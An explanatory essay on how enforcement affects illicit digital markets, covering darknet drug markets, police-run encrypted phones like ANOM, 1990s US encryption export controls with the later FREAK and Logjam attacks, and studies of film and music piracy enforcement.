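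*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) used bitcoin payments to track 31 large markets between 2013 and 2019, of which 24 closed abruptly because of police raids or scams. Total trade fell only temporarily each time, as users moved to markets that were still open. The study didn't establish whether raids and scams have different effects. Results for single drugs are more mixed. *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, which followed 12 markets in 2019, found some signs of sellers moving elsewhere, scattering across several markets and switching to other drugs.

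Arresting the biggest sellers may reduce trade more than closing sites does. Soska and Christin found that about 70 percent of sellers never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods, while the top 1 percent, or roughly 94 people, made just over half of all sales.

### Why the police ran Hansa before closing it

In 2017, Dutch police tried to damage trust in the markets instead of just shutting one down. A tip had led them to the servers of a market called Hansa. In June, they had its administrators arrested in Germany and secretly took over the site. In early July, the FBI closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, with about 40,000 sellers and more than 200,000 customers. The FBI didn't announce the closure, so users had to guess why the site had vanished. Many moved to Hansa, where the Dutch police saw "a massive influx" of them, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity.

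The police turned off the encryption of private messages on Hansa, which let them read customers' addresses. Over 27 days they watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). On July 20, they closed the site and announced that they had been running it.

When police only seize a market, a seller loses his shop but keeps his reputation. After Hansa, trading on that reputation became dangerous, because the police might have connected the seller's name and key to a real person. To be safe, he had to abandon both and start again with no ratings. Buyers and sellers also learned that the police might be running whichever market they used next.

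*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied how sellers reacted by examining the 220 who joined the forum of another site, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. A search engine that matched sellers' names and PGP keys across markets showed that 131 of them had sold on AlphaBay, Hansa or both, and two-thirds of those 131 had changed neither their name nor their key. Only about 2 percent of the 220 came from Hansa alone, and 40 percent had no visible history. Sellers without a history began arriving in larger numbers just after the police revealed that they had run Hansa.

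This fits the idea that Hansa's sellers were starting over, but the evidence is thin. Some of the newcomers may really have been new, and van Wegberg and Verburgh don't give the share of newcomers in an ordinary month. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer sellers would have come from it anyway. Van Wegberg and Verburgh describe their results as first effects only.

The operation doesn't seem to have reduced total trade for long, since the bitcoin data up to 2019 show only temporary falls. The suspicion lasted longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* describes research by the security company Trend Micro, which found that users still worried that the police were watching a market or that its operators would rob them. Someone even set up a separate site to verify sellers.

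### Hydra and the markets since 2022

Hydra was a Russian-language market that took in 93 percent of all darknet market revenue in early 2022. Its sellers typically hid drugs in public places and sent buyers the location instead of using the mail. German police closed it in April 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Market Revenues Sink 50% in 2022* reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that the daily revenue of all markets fell nearly 90 percent, from $4.2 million just before the closure to $447,000 just after. Some of the lost revenue came from money laundering, which Hydra also offered. Total market revenue for the year was $1.5 billion, down from $3.1 billion in 2021. The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022* gives a slightly lower figure for 2022 from the same company.

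Some of Hydra's biggest sellers opened their own websites, which saved them the market's commission. Revenue at these single-seller shops grew at first but had dropped by June, as new markets drew customers back. TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency, judged in *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* that the markets had recovered by the end of the year. The largest successor, Mega, received nearly $40 million in March 2023, according to Flashpoint's *Crypto Cashouts and Closures*. Hydra had been taking in over $100 million a month, but Mega was competing with four other major markets.

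The closure may have made the drugs worse for a time. Users and harm-reduction workers told Robinson (2022), a reporter for the Moscow Times, that purity had fallen, scams had become more common and sales were moving to the messaging app Telegram. They had no systematic measurements, but one would expect these problems when buyers lose a market that had deterred sellers from cheating.

Darknet markets received nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026). TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that their revenue grew by 20 percent that year. Such figures usually rise later as companies identify more of the accounts involved. These markets are still only a small part of the drug trade. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* cites an estimate of about €750,000 a day for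 the sites serving Europe, or roughly €270 million a year.

English-language markets have become less stable. Abacus, the largest in the West, vanished in July 2025, and TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* concludes that its operators probably stole users' money. It says most new Western markets are crude sites whose owners plan to make quick money and disappear, and that users are moving to single-seller shops and Telegram. When a market goes offline, users often can't tell whether its operators stole their money or the police took it down. CyberInsider's *Largest Western Darknet Market Abacus Vanishes in Suspected Exit Scam* reports that two earlier markets, Nemesis and Monopoly, went offline without explanation months before related arrests.

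Police also target individual sellers. In November 2026, the FBI announced the results of Operation TorNado, which had run since May 2025 in 14 countries. Officers made 354 arrests and seized 5.7 metric tons of drugs and $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). If the markets' revenue stayed at its 2025 rate, the seized money equaled about 6 percent of their revenue over those 18 months.

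Escrow has spread beyond drugs. TRM Labs estimates that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks, whose customers include online scammers and people evading sanctions, handled over $103 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $123 million in 2020. The 2025 total is about 40 times what darknet markets received, although much of it is money passing through these services rather than payment for goods.

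### Phones that the police could read

Traffickers who deal in large quantities need to talk to partners abroad without the police listening. In the 2010s, many paid for modified phones. EncroChat, a popular brand in Europe, charged about €1,000 for a handset and €1,500 for every six months of service. The company removed the camera, microphone and GPS, installed an encrypted messaging app and set up a code that erased the phone. EncroChat had about 60,000 users.

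French police read EncroChat messages without breaking the encryption. They found the company's servers in France and, from April 2020, used them to send customers' phones software that copied the messages stored on each phone. For about two months, police in several countries followed traffickers' plans almost in real time. EncroChat discovered the intrusion in June and told its customers to throw their phones away. By 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests.

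The arrests had little visible effect on British drug users. People interviewed for *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK* noticed no real change in retail prices. One police officer estimated that wholesale prices of cocaine and heroin had risen by as much as £10,000 per kilogram in some regions, and suggested that dealers were diluting their drugs instead of charging more. The pandemic disrupted smuggling at the same time, so the arrests may not have caused the wholesale increase.

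The FBI went further and sold the phones itself. In 2018, it closed the phone company Phantom Secure. One of the company's former distributors was developing a new phone, ANOM, and offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had a hidden feature added that sent them a readable copy of every message. The distributor then sold ANOM through dealers whom criminals already trusted. When the authorities moved against a rival, Sky, in March 2021, the number of active ANOM users roughly tripled to about 9,000, much as AlphaBay's closure had sent customers to Hansa. The police revealed the operation that June, after collecting 27 million messages, and arrested about 800 people.

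Buyers of illegal goods often have to trust suppliers they can't check. A lawful phone company can let outside experts inspect its product and publish what they find, but a company that serves criminals can't easily do that. The problem is worse for phones than for drugs, because a drug user will often notice a weak or missing delivery and can warn others, while a buyer can't tell from using a phone that it copies every message to the police. People who buy resold access to an AI model face a similar problem, because they can't see which model they are using.

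ANOM's customers relied on the reputations of its dealers, who didn't know that the FBI was involved. Criminals kept buying encrypted phones even after the police explained how ANOM had worked. In 2024, Australian police announced that they had read messages on another brand, Ghost, by altering the updates its operator sent out. Ghost's customers had been paying about 2,350 Australian dollars for a phone and six months of service.

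## Encryption software under US export controls, 1991 to 2000

Anyone can now download encryption as strong as what EncroChat's customers paid for. Until 1996, an American who sent such software abroad without a license could face the same charge as an arms smuggler. The government relaxed the rules in stages and gave up most of them in 2000. The controls kept strong encryption out of most ordinary products for years, but they failed to stop determined people from getting it. People often cite the episode as proof that governments can't control code.

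### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption software uses a key, a string of binary digits (bits), to turn a readable message into one that nobody can read without the right key. After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption were military, so in 1954 the US government put it on its Munitions List as part of a wider Cold War system of controls on technology. Exporters then needed a license from the State Department. Banks began to need encryption for wire transfers in the 1960s, and personal computers later brought it to the public, but encryption stayed on the list.

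The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court ruling on the controls, quotes a senior State Department official's explanation of them. He argued that if encryption products spread, foreign armed forces, terrorists, drug smugglers and other foreign targets could more easily hide information from American intelligence. The government could tolerate foreigners using encryption that its own codebreakers could break, so the rules came to depend on key length.

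The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in 13 days, and a thousand such computers would need 18 minutes. The thousand computers would need about two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe, for a 128-bit key.

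In 1992, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, agreed with a software trade group that products with 40-bit keys could get export approval within days. Anything much stronger generally needed an individual license.

### How PGP left the country

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and antinuclear activist, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") so that other activists could protect their messages and files. In June 1991, he gave it to two friends to put online. One of them posted it to a Usenet newsgroup, a public discussion board copied between computers around the world, and marked the post "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann thought the label would keep the program in the country, but it was only advisory, and foreign computers could still copy the post.

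PGP was free, came with its source code (the text programmers write) and never used keys shorter than 128 bits. It soon had users overseas. Nobody needed to pay a smuggler for it, so the US export ban created no black market like the one for drugs. Most other countries did not forbid using PGP, so users there had no penalty to fear. The main person at risk was Zimmermann, who wrote the program.

In February 1993, Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation for exporting munitions without a license. The US Customs Service had opened the investigation after a report from RSA Security, which was in a licensing dispute with him over an encryption method that PGP used. Zimmermann has said he had no part in distributing the program abroad. The government closed the case in early 1996 without charging anyone.

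While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a hardback book. In his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), Zimmermann explained that he was publishing it because of a dispute about civil liberties. The government could require a license to export software, but the First Amendment protects the export of books. A reader abroad could scan the pages, convert the images to text and build a working copy of PGP with free tools. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version.

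No court ruled on whether exporting PGP this way was legal. But when the Commerce Department took over the controls in late 1996, its rules exempted printed source code while requiring a license for the same code on a floppy disk. According to the Ninth Circuit, the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Network Associates, which bought Zimmermann's company in 1997, relied on publishing the code to export PGP legally until the rules changed in 2000.

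### Browsers with weakened keys

Software companies couldn't ignore the rules in this way. They had offices that investigators could search, and they needed the same officials to approve their next product. In a 1996 National Research Council report that the Ninth Circuit cites, companies said this gave them a strong incentive not to criticize the controls in public.

Netscape, which made a leading web browser of the 1990s, therefore produced two editions. The American edition protected web traffic with 128-bit keys. The international edition also created 128-bit keys but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had only 40 left to guess. The American edition was so much trouble to download that most people used the international one, even in the United States. The email and office program Lotus Notes had a similar problem.

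The international edition also limited RSA keys to 512 bits. RSA lets two computers that have never communicated set up a secret key. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, or finding the primes that multiply to give it. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, so a 512-bit RSA key is far weaker than an ordinary 128-bit key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999.

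Browsers and websites had to communicate with both editions, so the designers of the web's encryption standard included weak modes for export. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, and the next version of the standard included an instruction to stop using these modes. But many programs kept them to stay compatible with older software.

### Security flaws fifteen years later

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used the old export modes against modern browsers. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe how it worked:

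1. A browser asks a website for a normal, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them intercepts the request and asks the website for an export-grade connection instead.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit RSA key and a signature proving that the key is genuine.
4. The attacker passes this key on to the browser. The browser should reject it, but because of a programming error it accepts.
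5. The attacker factors the key, and can then read and change everything that the browser and the website send each other.

*Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives three reasons, all mistaken, why experts had thought the leftover modes were harmless. First, browsers and websites were supposed to choose the strongest mode they shared, but the programming error affected Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and most mobile browsers. Second, experts thought almost no websites offered the weak modes, but more than a quarter of websites that used encryption still offered export-grade RSA. Third, factoring a new key for every connection seemed too much work, but many websites reused the same 512-bit key for days, so an attacker could factor it once and use it repeatedly.

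Factoring a key took hours on rented computers. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the key of the NSA's website. This let them insert content into the site but not enter the agency's network. An attacker also had to control part of the victim's connection, so Virus Bulletin considered the method better suited to governments than to ordinary criminals.

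A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on a secret key, which relies on a large prime number that both computers know. The export rules had limited this number to 512 bits as well. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites with encryption were vulnerable, and that 92 percent of those used one of two primes. After a week of computation for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam exploited a flaw in the encryption standard, so it worked even when the browser had no programming error.

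In March 2016, a third attack, DROWN, used another export-grade weakness and affected one in three encrypted websites. By then, according to Threatpost, only about 1 percent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

Adrian and colleagues write that the original key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but that better computers and algorithms later let many others break them. They conclude that deliberately weakening encryption does lasting harm. Programmers share the blame, because they had fifteen years to remove the weak modes. But the modes existed only because of the export rules, and they exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

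### Is source code protected speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short, fixed-length code. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd. Snuffle turned almost any hash function into an encryption program, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the claim about the paper.

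Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules against publishing without official permission. In 1996 and 1997, a federal district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. She ordered the government to stop enforcing the rules against Snuffle, but according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended the order two weeks later so the government could appeal.

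In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or blueprint, can control a machine directly, without a human having to understand it. The majority replied that a computer can't run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, known as object code. It added that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also does something. For example, computers would soon obey spoken commands, but that wouldn't entitle the government to require a license to speak.

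The second answer is stronger than the first, since compiling a program may take only a few keystrokes. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, made this point and added that hardly anyone who obtains encryption code wants to read it. He considered exporting it conduct, like shipping a tool. Nelson accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim as an academic, but didn't think this justified striking down the rules for everyone.

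Even the majority left room for some restrictions on code. They objected mainly that officials could refuse a license for almost any reason, that the process had no firm deadline and that applicants couldn't appeal to a court. A licensing system with clear criteria and quick court review might have survived. The majority also noted that the government hadn't claimed publishing Snuffle would cause immediate harm to national security, one of the few accepted grounds for a prior restraint. They said much software is not expressive and left open whether object code has any protection. That question also matters for AI model weights, which people can't read as text either.

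On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened the rules. Bernstein challenged the new version, but in 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to return if the government made a concrete threat.

The withdrawn opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as one. A more durable ruling came in 2000, when another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, had brought the case. The court sent it back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

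### Why the government relaxed the rules

The government first tried to allow stronger encryption while keeping a way to read it. In the early 1990s, the NSA designed the Clipper chip to encrypt phone calls while giving the authorities a way to decrypt them. Manufacturers didn't want it, researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government had abandoned it by 1996. Late that year, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery", which would also give the authorities access. The government soon dropped that requirement too.

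| Date | What companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit encryption | A quick review |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit encryption | A promise to add key recovery by the end of 1998 |
| 1999 | 56-bit encryption and 1,024-bit RSA keys | No key recovery needed |
| 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | A government review of the product |

The 2000 rules also let people publish encryption source code online without a license.

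Historians usually give four causes for the end of the main controls: free copying, foreign suppliers, industry pressure and the lawsuits. Copying alone can't explain the timing, because PGP reached other countries in 1991 and the main controls lasted nearly nine more years. But copying did weaken the case for the controls, since any spy or smuggler who wanted strong encryption could already get it.

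Foreign suppliers put more direct pressure on the government. An American company that could sell only 40-bit products abroad risked losing customers to foreign competitors without that limit. Exporters of most other software could avoid the controls by showing that foreign companies already sold something similar, but the Ninth Circuit notes that the Commerce Department specifically denied this exception to encryption. The denial kept exporters from using the argument most likely to defeat the controls, but it put American companies at a disadvantage.

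Those companies also worried that publicity about weak encryption would slow the growth of online shopping, which requires customers to send their card numbers over the internet. Commercial pressure probably mattered most. Nearly every step in the table met a demand from companies that sold products, and the 2000 rules gave the most freedom to retail software.

The lawsuits probably had a narrower effect. Shortly after the May 1999 ruling, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the decision would force the government to rethink its whole approach if it survived, but described its survival as very uncertain. The ruling didn't survive, yet within months the government freed published source code, which was most of what Bernstein had asked for. Judging only by the timing, officials may have wanted to avoid a final defeat in court. Because all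 four pressures grew during the same years, nobody can measure their effects separately.

### Did the controls work?

The controls failed almost immediately to keep strong encryption from foreigners who were looking for it, because after a single upload the government couldn't recall the copies. But they kept the encryption in browsers weak for years, and most people used whatever came with their browser rather than looking for encryption themselves.

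Netscape's two browser editions are the best evidence that the export rules delayed strong encryption abroad. The company already had a strong browser and gave it to Americans who asked, so neither cost nor technical difficulty explains why foreigners got a weak one. The delay lasted roughly five years, from the first browsers with encryption in the mid-1990s until 2000. The rules had less effect on email, since PGP has been free to download since 1991 and much easier to export legally since 2000, but most people still don't use it, largely because managing keys is a nuisance.

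The delay's value to American intelligence is hard to judge because the NSA doesn't publish what it learned from traffic encrypted with 40-bit keys. Governments and criminal groups with secrets to protect had the most reason to switch to stronger encryption, so the controls may have worked best against people of little interest to spies. But even serious targets can be careless, and an agency that collects large amounts of traffic benefits when weak encryption is the default.

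The rules also deterred some individuals. In declarations Bernstein submitted to the court, Junger said he had held back his work for fear of breaking the law, and another person reported that the State Department had found him in violation for posting an encryption program online. Many others published anyway, and a ban on copying fails if even one of them succeeds, because one anonymous person can make a program available to the whole world. It is easier to prevent a program from being installed by default, because putting it on millions of computers usually takes a large company, which the government can find and punish.

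### The rules that remain

The Bureau of Industry and Security still controls commercial encryption, though most companies can now export ordinary products after classifying them correctly or submitting them for a single review. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses nonstandard methods. Stricter rules apply to custom encryption software and to exports to some countries, including China and Russia. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria face the tightest restrictions. Encryption designed for military use is still on the Munitions List and requires a State Department license to export.

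## Pirated films, music and software

Copyright law forbids people to share most films, songs and computer programs without the owner's permission, but copying them costs almost nothing. Pirated files, like PGP, are usually free, so the police have no street price to push up. Enforcement can still make piracy less convenient, and several studies have measured how many people then pay for the legal product instead.

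### DeCSS and the problem of the last copy

Film studios encrypted their DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS) so that a disc would play only on a machine that held a secret key. Each manufacturer got its own key from an industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, and promised to keep it secret. Hundreds of manufacturers signed up, and carelessness by any one of them could undermine the studios' protection.

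In October 1999, a program called DeCSS appeared online. It unscrambled DVDs, so people could play them on unlicensed machines or save copies of almost the same quality. In *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal recounts the association's explanation that someone had extracted a key from the software of one licensee, Xing. Many people who wanted DeCSS were Linux users rather than pirates. Linux, a free operating system, apparently had no licensed DVD player.

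As with encryption software, one upload was enough to make copies widely available. People who lacked the skill to break CSS could download DeCSS, and once someone had used it to put a film online, others could get the film without the disc or the program.

In November 1999, the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites and their hosts remove DeCSS or links to it. About 25 sites came down. By late December, the association had found the program or links to it on at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries. About 93 of those pages were still up. If the lawyers had had a 99 percent chance of removing each page, independently of the others, their chance of removing all 118 would have been 0.99¹¹⁸, or about 31 percent, and people could have replaced the rest from a single surviving copy.

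The association sued on December 27, naming the operators of every offending site it could identify. Angry programmers tried to spread the code as widely as possible before the trial. They handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the program on T-shirts and held contests for new ways to distribute it. One programmer later explained how the program worked in 465 haiku. Nobody counted the copies before and after, but the lawsuit appears to have backfired, because it advertised DeCSS to people who had never heard of it and made copying a small file a form of protest.

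In January 2000, a California court ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. The judge feared that otherwise anyone who stole a trade secret could destroy it by publishing it quickly and widely. The appeals court overturned the order in 2004. According to DWW's *California appellate court rules DeCSS ban unlawful*, the code was already so widely available that it had probably stopped being a secret before the association asked for the ban.

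The studios did better in New York, where they relied on a 1998 law against distributing tools that break copy protection, whether or not the tools are secret. A judge ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take DeCSS off its website. The magazine then linked to many other sites that had the program, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". In August 2000, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York banned the links as well, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. The judge agreed with the majority in Bernstein's case that code can be speech, but held that the government may still regulate what the code does. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001. The studios could stop a magazine with a known publisher, but DeCSS remained easy to find elsewhere.

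### Release groups and BitTorrent

Most people who download pirated files play no part in sourcing them. From the 1980s, small, secretive groups competed to be the first to release pirated copies of new software, and later music and films. Typically one member supplied the product, often from a job at a factory, shop or studio. Another removed the copy protection or compressed the file, and others copied it to private servers, from which it leaked to the public. Members worked mainly for prestige and early access to other groups' files. Dell Glover, a supplier who worked at a CD factory in North Carolina, smuggled out nearly 2,000 albums over several years, some of them weeks before they went on sale.

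Piracy groups were an obvious target for police because a few people supplied so many others. In December 2001, police in several countries raided DrinkOrDie, a well-known software piracy group, and some of its members went to prison. Other groups carried on because they needed little money or equipment, and plenty of people had jobs that gave them early access to new releases.

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers, but its own servers kept the list of who had which song. Record companies sued, and Napster shut down in July 2001 after a court ordered it to keep copyrighted songs off the service. Worldwide revenue from recorded music halved in the ten years after Napster's launch. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, caution that this timing doesn't prove piracy was the cause, but most studies they review find that piracy reduces sales.

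BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, needs no central server to hold or send the files. It works as follows:

1. Someone who has a film makes a small file, called a torrent, that lists the film's pieces with a digital fingerprint for each.
2. People who want the film open the torrent, and a computer called a tracker tells them who else is sharing it.
3. They download different pieces from different people and check each piece against its fingerprint, so nobody can slip in a piece that doesn't match.
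4. While they download, they also upload the pieces they already have.

The person who first shared the film can leave once the other users have all the pieces between them. Popular files tend to download faster because everyone who joins helps to distribute them. Later versions of BitTorrent let users find each other without a tracker, so there was no longer a single machine that a court could order shut down. In 2023, people used BitTorrent to spread the leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA model.

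Users still need to find the torrents, usually on a website. The best-known site, The Pirate Bay, stores a searchable list of links, not the films themselves. Anyone can copy the list and put it up at another address.

### What happened when Megaupload closed

Many pirates preferred cyberlockers, a simpler method that brought back central servers. A cyberlocker is a website that stores people's files and lets others download them through a link. Megaupload, one of the largest, held 25 million gigabytes and reportedly accounted for 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. American prosecutors alleged that it rewarded people for uploading popular files and earned over $175 million from advertising and subscriptions. In January 2012, the US Justice Department seized its servers, and within days users could no longer reach any of the files.

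Danaher and Smith obtained weekly figures for digital film sales and rentals from three major studios in 12 countries. Sales might have changed that winter even without Megaupload's closure, so they compared countries where the site was popular with countries where it wasn't. In December 2011, about 17 percent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 percent in the United States. After the closure, sales and rentals rose more, relative to their earlier trend, in the countries that had used Megaupload most. They estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks.

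The estimate relies heavily on a few countries, such as Spain and France, where Megaupload was especially popular. The extra revenue was also small relative to the film business. Digital sales, rentals and subscriptions made up 7 percent of world spending on films in 2012, so even an 8.5 percent rise in all of them would have added only about 0.6 percent to the total.

Cinemas may not have gained from the closure. Tom's Hardware's *Research* describes a study of 1,344 films in 49 countries, which found that box office revenue fell slightly afterwards, though not always by a statistically significant amount. But revenue rose for films showing on more than 500 screens. One possible explanation is that smaller films, which can't afford much advertising, benefit when people who pirated them recommend them to friends who pay.

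### Blocking one site and blocking many

Governments often can't seize a pirate site's servers because the servers are abroad. Courts in more than 25 countries have instead ordered internet providers to stop connecting their customers to particular sites. The files stay online, and customers can get around the block by using another pirate site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

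Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. They used records from a company that pays volunteers to let it track their browsing. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people. The blocks affected nearly everyone in the country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so they tested whether people who had used the blocked sites more often changed their behavior more. The table shows their results alongside those of earlier studies they review.

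| Action | Country | Effect on legal sales or use |
|---|---|---|
| Block on The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Britain | No lasting increase |
| Block on 19 sites, 2013 | Britain | Visits to paid streaming sites up 8% |
| Block on 53 sites, 2014 | Britain | Visits to paid streaming sites up 7–12% |
| Closure of Kino.to, a site that listed links | Germany | No increase |
| Warnings, then penalties, for people who download | France | Digital music sales up about 25% |
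| Law making it easier to take pirates to court | Sweden | Music sales up 36% for six months, then back to normal |

The British percentages apply to people who had used the blocked sites, not to the whole population.

Danaher and colleagues argue that blocking many sites works better because it forces people to search for new ones. Suppose 60 pirate sites are popular and a viewer knows three of them. If a court blocks one site, he still has at least two. If it blocks 53 at random, there is about a two-thirds chance that he has none left. He would then have to find a new site, learn to use it and risk infecting his computer. A subscription for £7 to £10 a month may seem worth the money by comparison.

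In the 2013 results, visits to cyberlockers that were still available fell, but visits to the remaining torrent sites did not. Some of the blocked sites listed links to files on cyberlockers, so the loss of convenient links explains this pattern better than fear does. If the large round of blocking had frightened people by suggesting that the authorities were serious about piracy, visits to both should have fallen.

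Legal alternatives also improved between 2012 and 2013. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and people who lost their favorite pirate site then had fewer good legal services to try. The German result suggests that removing a single site does little anyway, but the British study can't fully separate the effect of blocking more sites from the effect of better legal services.

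It is also unclear how much piracy continued after the first block. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. They may have pirated less, downloaded more on each visit or used copies of the site that the researchers didn't track.

The evidence from all three rounds has further weaknesses. Danaher and colleagues followed people for only three months after each round, so they would have missed any users who found new pirate sites later. For 2012 and 2013, they had only averages for ten groups of users. Under a stricter statistical test, the 2013 increase in legal viewing was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the big studios, gives money to their research center. Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking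 Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that he is guaranteed the right to publish whatever he finds.

### Cheap legal supply

Legal services probably won over more viewers than blocking did. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought British streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers. Netflix alone gained 1.9 million subscribers in Britain between 2014 and 2015, so the blocks account for at most about 3 percent of its growth.

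Recent data support this. MUSO, a company that sells anti-piracy services, counts visits to pirate websites in its *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026). Visits for music fell 40 percent in 2025, but visits for television fell only 14 percent. A single music subscription usually includes almost every popular song, whereas television viewers may need several subscriptions to see everything they want. Visits for books and comics barely fell. Most of these were for manga, Japanese comics that fans often translate before the official publisher does.

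Software piracy fell by 25 percent. MUSO attributes the fall partly to programs that customers rent and use over the internet. Such a program can run largely on the seller's servers, so the customer never has a complete copy to share.

In Russia, many foreign films have been missing from legal services since Western studios left in 2022. Citing data from the security company F6, the Russian film site Фильм Про reported in *Доходы пиратов выросли в первом полугодии 2026-го до $17,3 млн* (2026) that visits to pirate sites rose by 5.7 percent in the first half of 2026, and that analysts blamed the missing films. About 57 percent of foreign cinema releases appeared on pirate sites, compared with 10 percent of Russian ones. Some of that gap may arise because foreign films are often already online in other countries, so pirates can get a good copy.

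Enforcement and cheap legal supply also make each other more effective. Blocking a pirate site can move people to a legal service only if one exists, and a paid service competes more easily with free files when those files are hard to find.

### Has piracy risen again?

Visits to pirate sites rose in the early 2020s and have since fallen. Akamai, an internet company, reported 132 billion visits in the first nine months of 2021, a rate of about 176 billion a year. MUSO's *Unlicensed Demand Report* (2023) put the 2022 total at over 219 billion. MUSO's later figures imply about 229 billion in 2023, 216 billion in 2024 and 186 billion in 2025. The 2025 fall was partly due to the Hollywood strikes of 2023, which left fewer new films to pirate.

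The European Union shows a similar decline. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) reports that the average internet user visited pirate sites 9.2 times a month in the latest data, down from 10.2 in 2023. These figures also come from MUSO's tracking, so they aren't an independent check.

Counting visits to free websites leaves out a growing part of piracy. Pirate IPTV services sell hundreds of television channels over the internet for a small fee, which makes them a true black market. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO (2024), found that visits to websites where people sign up for these services rose by 10 percent in 2023, but it has no data on how much subscribers watch. Free sports streams are growing too. Solon (2026) reports in Bloomberg that the ten biggest pirate sports sites in Britain drew 1.6 billion views in the first half of 2025,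 far more than a year earlier, and that advertising by unlicensed gambling companies funds most of these sites. Some of the people missing from MUSO's count may therefore have switched to another kind of piracy.

### Casual and determined users

Blocking pirate sites deters people who pirate only while it is easy, and these can include heavy users. In the 2014 British data, the heaviest users' monthly visits to pirate sites, blocked and unblocked, fell from about 264 to 78, while their visits to paid streaming sites rose from 1.0 to 3.2. Some of the drop in piracy would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had grouped people by their earlier use, and unusually heavy use tends not to last. But many heavy users seem to have pirated out of convenience.

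None of the measures in the table made films or songs unavailable to someone determined to find them. Danaher, Smith and Telang acknowledge that people with technical skill can still reach blocked sites, and a VPN takes only a few minutes to set up.

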